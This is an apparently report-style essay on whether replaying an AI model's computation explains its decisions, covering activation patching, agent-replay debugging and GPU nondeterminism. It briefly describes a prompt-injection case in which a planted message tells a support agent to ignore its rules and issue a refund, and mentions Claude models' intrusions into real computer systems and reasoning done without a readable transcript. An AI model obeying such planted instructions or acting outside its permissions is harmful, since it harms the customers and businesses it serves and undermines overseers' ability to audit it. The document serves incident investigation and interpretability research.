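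The loan case could go wrong in a similar way. If the assistant had been given another person's credit file, studying its weights would not uncover the mistake, but the record kept for replay would contain the wrong file. Once the bank had confirmed that the right file led to a different decision, "the assistant read somebody else's file" might be all the explanation the applicant needed. The claim that replay explains nothing is therefore too strong, since replay can reveal a lot about faults in a run's inputs. It reveals less about hardware faults, because a re-run on a sound machine would not repeat a flipped bit. The results might then differ, which would show that something had gone wrong but not what.

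### A chip with every transistor on record

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much understanding people get from a complete low-level record of a computation. The experiment used a processor from the family found in the Apple I and the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections. Programmers used this map to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The processor is deterministic, so the researchers had a perfect record of a repeatable computation. They ran it as it started up three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and analysed the data with standard methods from neuroscience.

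Jonas and Kording already knew what a good explanation of a microprocessor would look like. Students of electrical engineering learn that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to act on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would recover any of this.

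The researchers first disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". Some transistors also switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it.

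Other methods found real structure. A statistical technique that reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals detected the chip's clock and the switching between reading and writing memory. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip stores running results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording judged that the results as a whole fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

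The study is good evidence that complete and exactly repeatable data do not produce understanding by themselves. The data were still useful, since the map of the transistors made the simulator possible. The study also does not show that low-level facts rule out a higher-level explanation, because engineers already have one for this chip. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they simulated only the start of each game, and they think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The misleading result about Donkey Kong shows that changing part of a replayed computation can affect the outcome and still leave the investigator with a wrong idea of what that part does.

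### How far the disagreement is about a word

Erasmus and colleagues separate explanation from understanding, so they can accept nearly all of this evidence. In their view, it shows that a trace is hard to use, not that the trace fails to explain.

The disagreement over the calculation's length and number of premises is mostly about terminology. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace an explanation, though usually not a good one, which is nearly what Erasmus and Brunet say. Lillicrap and Kording call it a complete description without understanding. All of them would expect the bank to have access to the same trace, and none would expect the loan officer to understand any more after reading it. Prasetya disagrees a little further, because on Kitcher's account economy is part of what makes something an explanation, and the understanding an explanation brings does not depend on who reads it. But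 Prasetya still expects nothing different from a replay.

The objection about contrast is harder to treat as a dispute over the meaning of "explanation". If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and approved her neighbour, a correct answer has to include a difference between them that affected the decisions. A trace of her own application cannot show one because it contains nothing about the neighbour's. Adding a trace of the neighbour's application would show every difference between the two calculations, including many changed activations that had no bearing on the result. To find the differences that mattered, the bank would have to change one thing at a time and run the model again.

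## The view that replay is a means of testing explanations

On the third view, replay is valuable because an unchanged re-run can serve as the control in an experiment. The bank could run such an experiment to test whether a missed payment led to its refusal.

In the loan case, the scores for "approve", "refer" and "decline" were 2.00, 1.39 and 0.70, and a draw of 0.91 gave "decline". Suppose removing the missed payment lowers the "decline" score to -0.30 and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities become about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06, and the same draw now gives "refer". Because nothing else changed, the bank can say that this refusal depended on the missed payment. An investigator who used a fresh draw could not conclude this from one run, because the original application would also have produced "refer" 30 percent of the time.

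### Debugging from a recording

Programmers already use replay in this way. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free debugging tool that began at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Because processors are mostly deterministic, rr records only what reaches a program from outside, mainly the results of its requests to the operating system and when something interrupted it. During replay, a program that originally read a file gets the same bytes without opening the file.

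During replay, interruptions have to arrive at exactly the same point as in the recorded run. Instruction counters on Intel and similar chips are too unreliable to locate that point, for example because they can count an instruction twice if the processor has to restart it. O'Callahan and colleagues found one dependable counter on modern Intel chips, which counts the conditional branches a program has completed. rr uses that count and the contents of the processor's registers to identify the point. It also runs only one thread at a time, since threads that write to the same memory at once could produce a different result on each run. For programs that do little in parallel, recording and replay each take less than twice the normal time.

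With a recording, a developer who finds a wrong value can work backwards to the instruction that wrote it. The debugger does this by returning to an earlier saved state and running forward again, so it may execute the same stretch of program many times. A developer can also measure things that nobody thought to record. *OmniLink* (2026), for example, presents a tool for checking whether programs with many simultaneous operations obey their specifications. When a log shows a violation, the tool's developers replay the run in rr, pause at the exact time logged for the suspicious operation, and inspect values that are missing from the log.

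Changing something in a recorded run is harder than inspecting it, because the recording may no longer match what the program does. An altered program may try to open a file that the original never opened, and the recording won't contain that file's contents. Something outside the recording then has to supply the data for the rest of the run.

For agents, Chawla and Koul get around this with what they call cut-point replay, in which some steps return their recorded results and others run live with new code. In one of their test incidents, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent's tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Cut-point replay passes the model's recorded request to a corrected version of the tool, which runs live and blocks the sale. Playing back every step could not test the correction, because it would return the recorded sale whatever the new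 code did.

Chawla and Koul measured this difference by making 192 small alterations to the corrected tools in their six incidents. Tests that ran the tool live detected 51, and tests that played back every step detected none. No test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of the others, because either the recorded input never reached the altered code or the alteration didn't affect the tool's decision on that input. Each recording tests only one input, so a correction that passes may still fail on another.

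Nakajima's system can branch a recorded run at any event and compare the two versions. If an investigator changes a setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the system serves the first 149 steps from stored responses and calls the model only from step 150 on. Nakajima presents this as a way to ask what would have happened otherwise. But the model's later answers are sampled anew, so an investigator cannot tell from a single branch whether a difference came from the setting or from chance.

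### Questions nobody can put to a person

A bank cannot rerun a loan officer's decision with the officer's memories restored and one fact about the applicant changed. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) bases an argument about American discrimination law on this difference between people and algorithms. People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them, since many choices happen automatically and people make up explanations afterwards. With access to an algorithm, an investigator can test how changing a particular feature of the applicant would have changed its decision.

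Kleinberg and colleagues hold that nobody can work out from the code alone what an algorithm will do, and that this is a mathematical limit as well as a human one: "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." They therefore base their case for transparency on experiments, along with records of how people built the algorithm.

Kleinberg and colleagues write about screening, where an organisation picks people from a pool of candidates. A "screener" algorithm scores each candidate, and a "trainer" algorithm produces the screener from past data. Suppose a company's screener recommends fewer women for sales jobs. It may be using gender directly, or the company may have trained it to predict an outcome that puts women at a disadvantage. The company may also have given it poor inputs, or the candidates may have differed on average before they applied. Re-running the screener with one feature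 changed can test whether it uses gender directly. Testing the choice of outcome requires the training data, because a new screener has to be trained. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make companies store the algorithms and the training data, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect.

The argument also applies to language models, but it is harder to change only one thing in their input. A typical screener takes a table as input, so an investigator can change one column and leave the rest alone. A language model might be given a covering letter. To change the applicant's gender, an investigator would have to change the name and the pronouns, and perhaps a sentence about captaining the women's hockey team. The investigator has to decide which of these details count as part of the applicant's gender, and two reasonable people could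 decide differently and get different results.

Chris Olah, who studies the inside of neural networks, makes a similar comparison with brains in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and the neurons change or die. Someone studying an artificial network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise. If the first recording missed something, they can record exactly the same neurons again. They can also switch a neuron off or set it to a chosen value. Olah cites researchers who removed trees and windows from a network's generated pictures by switching off particular neurons, and others who blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

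Researchers in different places can also study identical copies of the same network, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. Olah and colleagues regard neuron 447 in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a car detector, and anyone who doubts this can test the same neuron.

Brains are easier to interpret than AI models in some ways. *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* points out that long or widespread computation in a brain uses a lot of energy, which favours keeping related work close together, and that brain regions are fairly specialised. A neuroscientist therefore has some idea in advance of what a neuron is likely to be doing. Full access to a system also doesn't guarantee understanding it. Jonas and Kording could run their simulated chip as often as they liked and disable any transistor, but their standard methods still did not show them how it worked.

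### Replacing a value inside the model

Researchers can apply the same approach to the model's internal calculations with activation patching, which shows how much a chosen part of the network contributes to the difference between two outputs.

Suppose the bank's engineers write two applications that differ in a single word, with one reporting "no" missed payments and the other "two". The applications should contain the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. The engineers take the score for "approve" minus the score for "decline" as their measure. They then proceed as follows:

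1. They run the model on the application with no missed payments, called the clean input, and store the activations. The measure is 3.
2. They run it on the application with two missed payments, called the corrupted input. The measure is -1.
3. They run the corrupted input again, but when the calculation reaches one chosen component, such as the output of one layer at one position, they replace its value with the value stored from the clean run. The model calculates everything after that point as usual. The measure is now 2.

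The clean and corrupted runs are 4 points apart, and the replacement recovered 3 of those points:

recovered fraction = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

The engineers can repeat this for each component. The fraction is near 0 if restoring that component alone restores little of the difference for this pair of inputs, and near 1 if it restores almost all of it.

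A score of 0.75 doesn't mean the component is 75 percent responsible, because the scores of different components can add up to more than 1. If information about missed payments passes through one component and then another, replacing either might recover 0.75, for a total of 1.5. The opposite experiment can also give a different answer. Suppose the engineers put the corrupted value into the clean run and the measure falls only from 3 to 2.6, a tenth of the gap. The component's clean value is then enough to restore most of the difference in the corrupted run, but the clean run barely depends on it, perhaps because another part of the network carries the same information.

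A patched run also mixes values from two different inputs, so the network may end up in a state that no real application would produce. Its response to that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Engineers can partly guard against this by testing many pairs of applications and checking whether the same components matter in each.

### Changing a step in an agent's run

When an agent fails, the question is usually which step caused the failure, and Shah's Causal Agent Replay is a program for answering it. In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call moves the money, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision. Language models do poorly when asked to read the transcript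 and name the step at fault, with a best accuracy of about 14 percent on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs.

Shah treats the run as a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and sometimes on chance. An investigator sets one variable by hand, an operation written do(·), and the agent then makes all later decisions again. The program offers five such operations.

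| Operation | What the investigator changes | Use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | Nothing except the random draw at one step | See whether the agent would usually have decided to refund |
| do_action | The agent's action | Make the agent refuse, and see what it does next |
| do_observation | The result a tool returned | Return a different order record |
| do_context | The earlier history the agent reads | Delete the planted instruction |
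| do_policy | The model, from that step on | Let another model finish the conversation |

Because the model samples its answers, Causal Agent Replay runs the agent forward many times after each change and reports how often the outcome is bad, with a confidence interval. Resampling from points in a model's written reasoning works on the same principle.

To find the step at fault, the program keeps all the steps before a given one as recorded, resamples that step and lets the run continue. But resampling the order lookup also gives the agent a new chance to make the refund decision, so the lookup seems to matter even if it had no influence on that decision. Shah therefore looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Resampling a step after that point does not detectably make the run more likely to succeed.

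The rule is sensible, but its result can depend on how many times the investigator runs the agent. If resampling a late step would prevent the refund once in fifty tries, an investigator will probably miss the effect with twenty runs but find it with several thousand. The extra runs could therefore move the point of commitment to a later step, even though the agent has not changed.

The rule also can identify only one step, even when two were jointly responsible. For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could be added.

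Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. Shah gives the correct total effect as 1 - q², or 0.91, so each of those steps must go wrong with probability q = 0.3 when resampled. If both steps are resampled, the run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time. Keeping one recorded mistake raises this to 30 percent, and keeping both makes failure certain. A step's mistake therefore adds 0.21 if it comes first in the order and 0.70 if it comes second, for an average of 0.455. The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps, about 0 for the third, and 0.909 for the total.

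Testing one step at a time gives different results for the same run. Resampling the first step also resamples the second, so the failure rate falls from 100 to 9 percent. Resampling only the second reduces it to 30 percent. These effects, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to far more than the correct total. An engineer who followed the point-of-commitment rule would identify only the second step and might never look at the first, although fixing either step would have prevented the failure.

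Shah also tested the rule on an artificial run with one decisive step, and it found that step. Both tests used small causal models with answers that Shah had built in. They show that the calculations work when the causes are known, but not how often the program finds the right step in a real agent's failure, where there is no known answer to check against. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, and Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects. A bank that reran its agent a thousand times with a live payment system, for example, could issue a refund each time.

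### How often the tools give an answer

Being able to run such experiments does not guarantee an explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published an ambitious attempt to explain individual outputs using diagrams called attribution graphs. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from components called features that are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. For a given prompt, they ran the model, worked out how strongly each active feature influenced later ones, and drew the main influences as a graph from the input to the answer. They then tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model seemed to represent Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

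That is close to what the bank would want, namely an intermediate step that people can understand and an experiment that confirms it. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the Anthropic researchers' graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the researchers thought they had found only a small part of what the model was doing. For the rest, they had the weights, the prompt and every activation, and could repeat the computation, but still did not get a satisfying explanation.

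Other methods had similar problems. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams that mapped the same model's features got different results, and a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Replay alone cannot settle such a disagreement, because each team can reproduce its own map.

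Some newer results are more hopeful. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates from preliminary checks that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses this work in *I Can See Everything* (2026), considers it important but does not think it means interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what most neurons usually do would help someone investigating a refusal make better guesses about which ones to change, but they would still need an experiment to find out which ones that refusal depended on.

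Two leading research teams have turned towards narrower questions. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe fully how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

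One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is a growing need to investigate specific incidents, including Claude models' intrusions into real computer systems. These investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led to the decision. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators can therefore learn less from a stored transcript and have more reason to recompute the activations behind it.

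The change in priorities fits the view that replay is a tool for testing explanations. An investigator can test whether a model acted because of one sentence in its instructions by deleting the sentence, replaying the run and comparing the results. This does not require a full account of the network. The answer will cover less than researchers hoped for under the old programme, but an investigator is much more likely to get it.

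### Whether the experiment does all the explaining

A critic can accept these experiments and still deny that replay explains anything. In the patching example, the engineers learned about the component by replacing a value, and they would have learned nothing about it from running the corrupted application twice without the replacement. Debugging supports this objection. O'Callahan and colleagues say that Mozilla's developers noticed how much time programmers spend on deterministic bugs, which recur whenever the program runs under the same conditions. Programmers would not need to debug them if repeating a failure were enough to explain it.

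The critic is right about this, but people who value replay as a tool can agree, because they claim only that replay makes the comparison possible. How exact the replay has to be depends on the question. To find out whether the missed payment changed this particular refusal, the bank needs the original random draw as well as the model and the application. Activation patching needs the weights and the tokens but no random draw. For Shah's method, the investigator restores the agent's exact situation before a step, then deliberately lets the random draw vary.

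Experiments can mislead too. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and appeared to find brain regions that responded to emotional situations. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some regions passed the statistical test by chance. Méloux and colleagues warn that similar false findings are common in AI interpretability, where even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

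Exact replay does not protect against this kind of error. If the engineers tried thousands of components and kept the one with the highest recovered fraction, they will get 0.75 again every time they repeat the test on the same two applications. A better test is to state in advance what the component does, predict its effect on applications they have not tried, and compare the result with other possible explanations, as Méloux and colleagues recommend. The engineers could also apply the same procedure to a network with random weights. If it produces an equally convincing explanation there, the original explanation probably comes from the procedure.

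A simpler check is to rerun the original application before changing anything. Suppose the probability of "decline" is 0.15 on one unchanged run and 0.13 on the next. If removing a late phone bill then also gives 0.13, the bank has no reason to think the bill mattered.

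## Whether the original computation can be recovered exactly

A model can give "decline" a probability of 0.15 on one run and 0.13 on the next, even when the application, weights, settings and seed are all the same. This usually happens because computers round after every addition, and a busy server may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change the result.

### Why the order of addition matters

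Neural networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent, as in 1.23 × 10³. Thinking Machines gives an example in the programming language Python, where 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 1e20, so the first addition loses it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

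The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,230 three times. Each addition gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. If the computer adds the three fours first, it gets 12, and 1,230 + 12 = 1,242, which rounds to 1,240. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Each of the loan assistant's scores is a sum of thousands of products, which the computer can add in many different orders.

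### Why the order changes between runs

People often attribute differences between runs to concurrency. Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which core finishes first. Some GPU programs do this with an operation called an atomic add.

Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for language models because a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bit-for-bit identical results, even though the calculation used floating-point numbers and many cores.

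The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together to save time, does vary. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their work according to the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processors on the chip and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both processors have enough work without splitting any sum, so the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

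The loan applicant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. More traffic makes the batch larger, which changes the order of addition and slightly changes the scores. The server is deterministic, since exactly the same set of requests would give the same results again. But the applicant does not control the other requests, and the bank may not have logged them. Thinking Machines notes that the same thing happens on servers with ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips.

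Batch size is not the only thing that can regroup the additions. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that a server may process 150 tokens of text all at once, or process 100 and then generate the other 50 one by one, and that these group the sums differently. They write a request's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s the seed, M the model's code and weights, D the deployment (the serving software, the type of chip and the number of chips), T a set of choices about kernels fixed in advance, and B the state of the batch. The output is batch-invariant if F(x, s; M, D, T; B) = F(x, s; M, D, T; B′) for any two batch states B and B′. It may still change when D changes, which matters if an investigator has a different chip.

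### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding errors do not change the text. At a temperature of zero, a token changes only if the error is larger than the gap between the two highest scores. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1 percent of positions, and that running the same model in BF16 on another type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063.

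An error of 0.06 in a score would not change the loan assistant's final word. At a temperature of zero, the assistant chooses "approve", which scores 0.61 higher than "refer". At a temperature of 1, the range for "decline" starts at 0.85, and changing its score by 0.06 would move that boundary by less than 0.01, so the draw of 0.91 would still select "decline".

A long answer gives rounding many more chances. If each token has a probability p of changing, the chance that at least one of L tokens changes is

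1 - (1 - p)^L

With p = 0.001, a single token changes in one run out of 1,000 on average, but a text of 1,000 tokens changes in 63 percent of runs. Cooper and colleagues estimated p from their measured gaps and errors and used this formula to predict how often texts would differ. Their predictions were typically about one and a half times the observed rate, which is close given that the rates ranged from 0.08 to 100 percent. So if the assistant writes a page of reasoning before its decision, a re-run is likely to depart from the original in the reasoning.

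When one token changes, it becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the text usually changes too. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server that was also handling other traffic. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

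Researchers at Thinking Machines asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but they diverged when giving Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

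### Keeping the order fixed

Three kinds of operation in a forward pass add up long lists of numbers, and Thinking Machines changed the kernels for each.

Normalisation rescales each token's activations using the average of their squares. A kernel normally gives all of a token's activations to one core, but if the batch is small it can save time by splitting them among idle cores. The simplest fix is never to split a token's activations, which leaves those cores idle. This adds little time, because a small batch runs quickly anyway.

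In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. When the batch is small, kernels may split these sums or switch to a different chip instruction, which can add the products in a different order. Using one configuration for every batch size avoids this, but Thinking Machines' version was about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's library.

Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions, is harder to reproduce exactly because its sums run over the tokens in the text. Servers store results for earlier tokens in a cache and may process them separately from new ones. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are in the cache and 48 are new, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 are new, it needs only four, so the sums are grouped differently. Adding the new tokens to the cache before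 calculating attention removes this difference.

Long texts also need several cores. The usual method divides the text into equal pieces, and the number of pieces depends on how busy the chip is. A text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250 on one run and two of 500 on another. Thinking Machines instead used a fixed piece size, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

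In a separate speed test, a smaller model wrote 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. The standard vLLM software took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds.

### What exactness costs now

That last figure is a slowdown of about 62 percent, which engineers have since reduced. SGLang, another widely used serving engine, built on the same kernels, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent. In tests of 50 trials each, the standard mode gave up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode also let users set a seed for each request, so that runs with a temperature above zero would repeat. At launch, it did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights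 for each token and include many of the largest open models.

A deterministic mode can slow down everyone who shares the server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative is to generate text the fast way and check it afterwards. The server recomputes each block of recent tokens in a pass that always has the same shape, so it adds the numbers in the same order every time. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the checking pass, and generates the rest again. More than half of the requests they examined needed no corrections. When one of the 11 requests had to be repeatable, the server generated 911 tokens per second. The bank could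 use this method only for loan decisions and leave its general chatbot unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant. They observed that most standard kernels then give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates text in batches of 256 places, filling empty places with dummy entries. It produced 15 to 324 percent more text per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. With only one real request, most of the computation goes to dummy entries, and the system was slower than the batch-invariant mode when batches had more than 64 places.

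Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually. Results can still change with batch size because the engine uses it to choose between kernels, so their system fixes those choices before the server starts. This system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They replayed 512 seeded answers from each of three models, and every replay matched the original bit for bit.

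In the same study, Xin and colleagues used standard software to run Qwen3-30B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of traffic. The text changed with the traffic on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. Overall accuracy barely changed, so someone who looked only at the average score would not have noticed.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and use, and reports that they slow text generation only negligibly. Speed is therefore a much weaker reason to give up exact replay than it was in 2025.

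Both seeded sampling and the kernels need testing. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode reproduced seeded answers when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling. When one other request in the batch always took the top token, or sampled only from the most likely ones, the seeded answers changed in all 20 of their tests.

### Turning it on afterwards

Batch invariance helps recover an earlier run only if it was enabled during that run. Suppose a bank used standard software when it refused the loan, and switches to a deterministic mode when the applicant complains. The bank will now get the same answer every time, but not necessarily the one she got. An investigator looking into one of the eight "New York City" texts might get "Queens, New York" on every deterministic re-run and wrongly conclude that someone had edited the record.

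In principle, an investigator could reproduce the original results by rebuilding the batches, because the server would repeat its results if it received the same work in the same groups. The investigator would need a record of the batch size at every token and how the engine divided the work. The other customers' text would not be needed because, as Gond and colleagues explain, other requests affect a result only by changing how the kernels group the additions.

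A matching re-run doesn't prove that the software is batch-invariant. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that some changes in batch size left a request's output unchanged because the kernels happened to add numbers in the same order. A bank that tested replay a few times on a quiet afternoon could get a perfect match each time and still fail to reproduce a decision made during a busy hour.

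Recomputing activations from the recorded tokens keeps the text from diverging, but the activations may still differ slightly from the originals. When Xin and colleagues recomputed a model's answers with standard training software, between 1 and 48 percent of token probabilities matched the originals bit for bit. For most explanations a near match is enough. An engineer who wants to know whether a missed payment raised the score for "decline" by 1 point does not need the seventh digit. Exactness matters when two tokens had almost the same score, or when the engineer needs to rule out rounding as the cause of a small difference between two runs.

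### Running on a different chip

The guarantees described so far apply to one deployment. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format and number of chips that share the model. An investigator may face several of these changes at once, since companies replace their GPUs and update their software.

Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on three types of Nvidia GPU, the A100, L40S and H100, at temperature zero with identical software. In BF16, 31 to 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and test, produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. Nvidia's library uses different kernels for different chips, and the chips' specialised matrix units round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

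Greater precision makes changes in the text rare. The existing LayerCast method does the arithmetic in a 32-bit format, and with it no more than 0.51 percent of problems differed in any test. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order of addition and avoided the specialised matrix units, using only operations whose rounding follows a published standard. With these changes, the model's matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three GPUs. In the full tests, the output for one problem still differed. They traced the difference to an attention kernel on the H100 that they had not changed. It introduced an error of about 0.00000006, which grew through the network until it decided a near-tie. The final answer was still the same.

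*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) disagrees about the cause, attributing differences between chips to the rounding that happens when one kernel shortens its results to 16 bits before passing them to the next, not to the arithmetic inside the kernels. Results from Cooper and colleagues suggest that both matter. Keeping more digits removed nearly all the changes in the text, which fits the rounding explanation, but the underlying scores still differed at most positions until the order of addition was also fixed. They also found that each tenfold gain in precision makes changes about ten times rarer but never eliminates them. Higher precision may therefore be enough to reproduce the text, but reproducing the exact bits also requires a fixed order of addition.

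If the original type of GPU is no longer available, software can imitate it. Cooper and colleagues describe Hawkeye, a system that reproduces the arithmetic of particular Nvidia matrix units on an ordinary processor. It is at least ten times slower, which would be tolerable for checking one disputed loan decision but not for a million routine checks.

### What hosted services promise

Many organisations use a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI. They do not have the weights, cannot see how requests are batched and cannot choose the chip. Some services have offered a seed setting, but with weak guarantees of reproducibility.

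In its documentation, OpenAI promises only a "best effort" to repeat an answer when the seed and other settings match. Each response includes a code called a system fingerprint, which changes when OpenAI alters the configuration of its servers, perhaps a few times a year. OpenAI says that if the fingerprint matches too, the outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service, warns in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint both match, and that longer responses tend to vary more.

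OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the company's newer interface, Responses, has no seed setting and that the older one, Chat Completions, marks it as deprecated. Users in another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, advise using the older interface to set a seed. These are customers' accounts, not OpenAI announcements.

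A customer of such a service should therefore store every response when it arrives, because it may be impossible to reproduce. The customer can use a fingerprint to detect that the servers have changed since then, but not to restore the old ones.

### Agents whose surroundings also change

An investigator replaying an agent's run must also restore its tools, databases and clocks, some of which are easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the model received different text on the second day. In one comparison, outputs for up to about 38 percent of problems therefore appeared to differ between GPUs, when the true figure was zero. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

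Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well an agent's surroundings can be restored. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things such as email, music and payments, in which an agent completes tasks by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 by an agent based on GPT-4o. They then executed the recorded code in a fresh copy of AppWorld without calling the model again, so this tested only whether the apps would respond as before.

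The archive's settings gave a seed of 123, but Liu and Lu did not know exactly when the original software had applied it. They tried setting it once at the start and resetting it before every step. They ran each case twice each way and counted it as reproduced only if both runs matched. The number of cases reproduced depended heavily on what they compared.

| What had to match the archive | Seed set once | Seed reset before every step |
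|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from login tokens, the strings an app issues to show that a user has logged in. AppWorld partly randomises when they expire, so the tokens in the printed output changed. This stopped 25 cases, but when Liu and Lu ran the rest of the code anyway, 24 ended with the right database and test results, and the other was too slow to finish. In four more cases, the printed output matched but the phone app's data did not.

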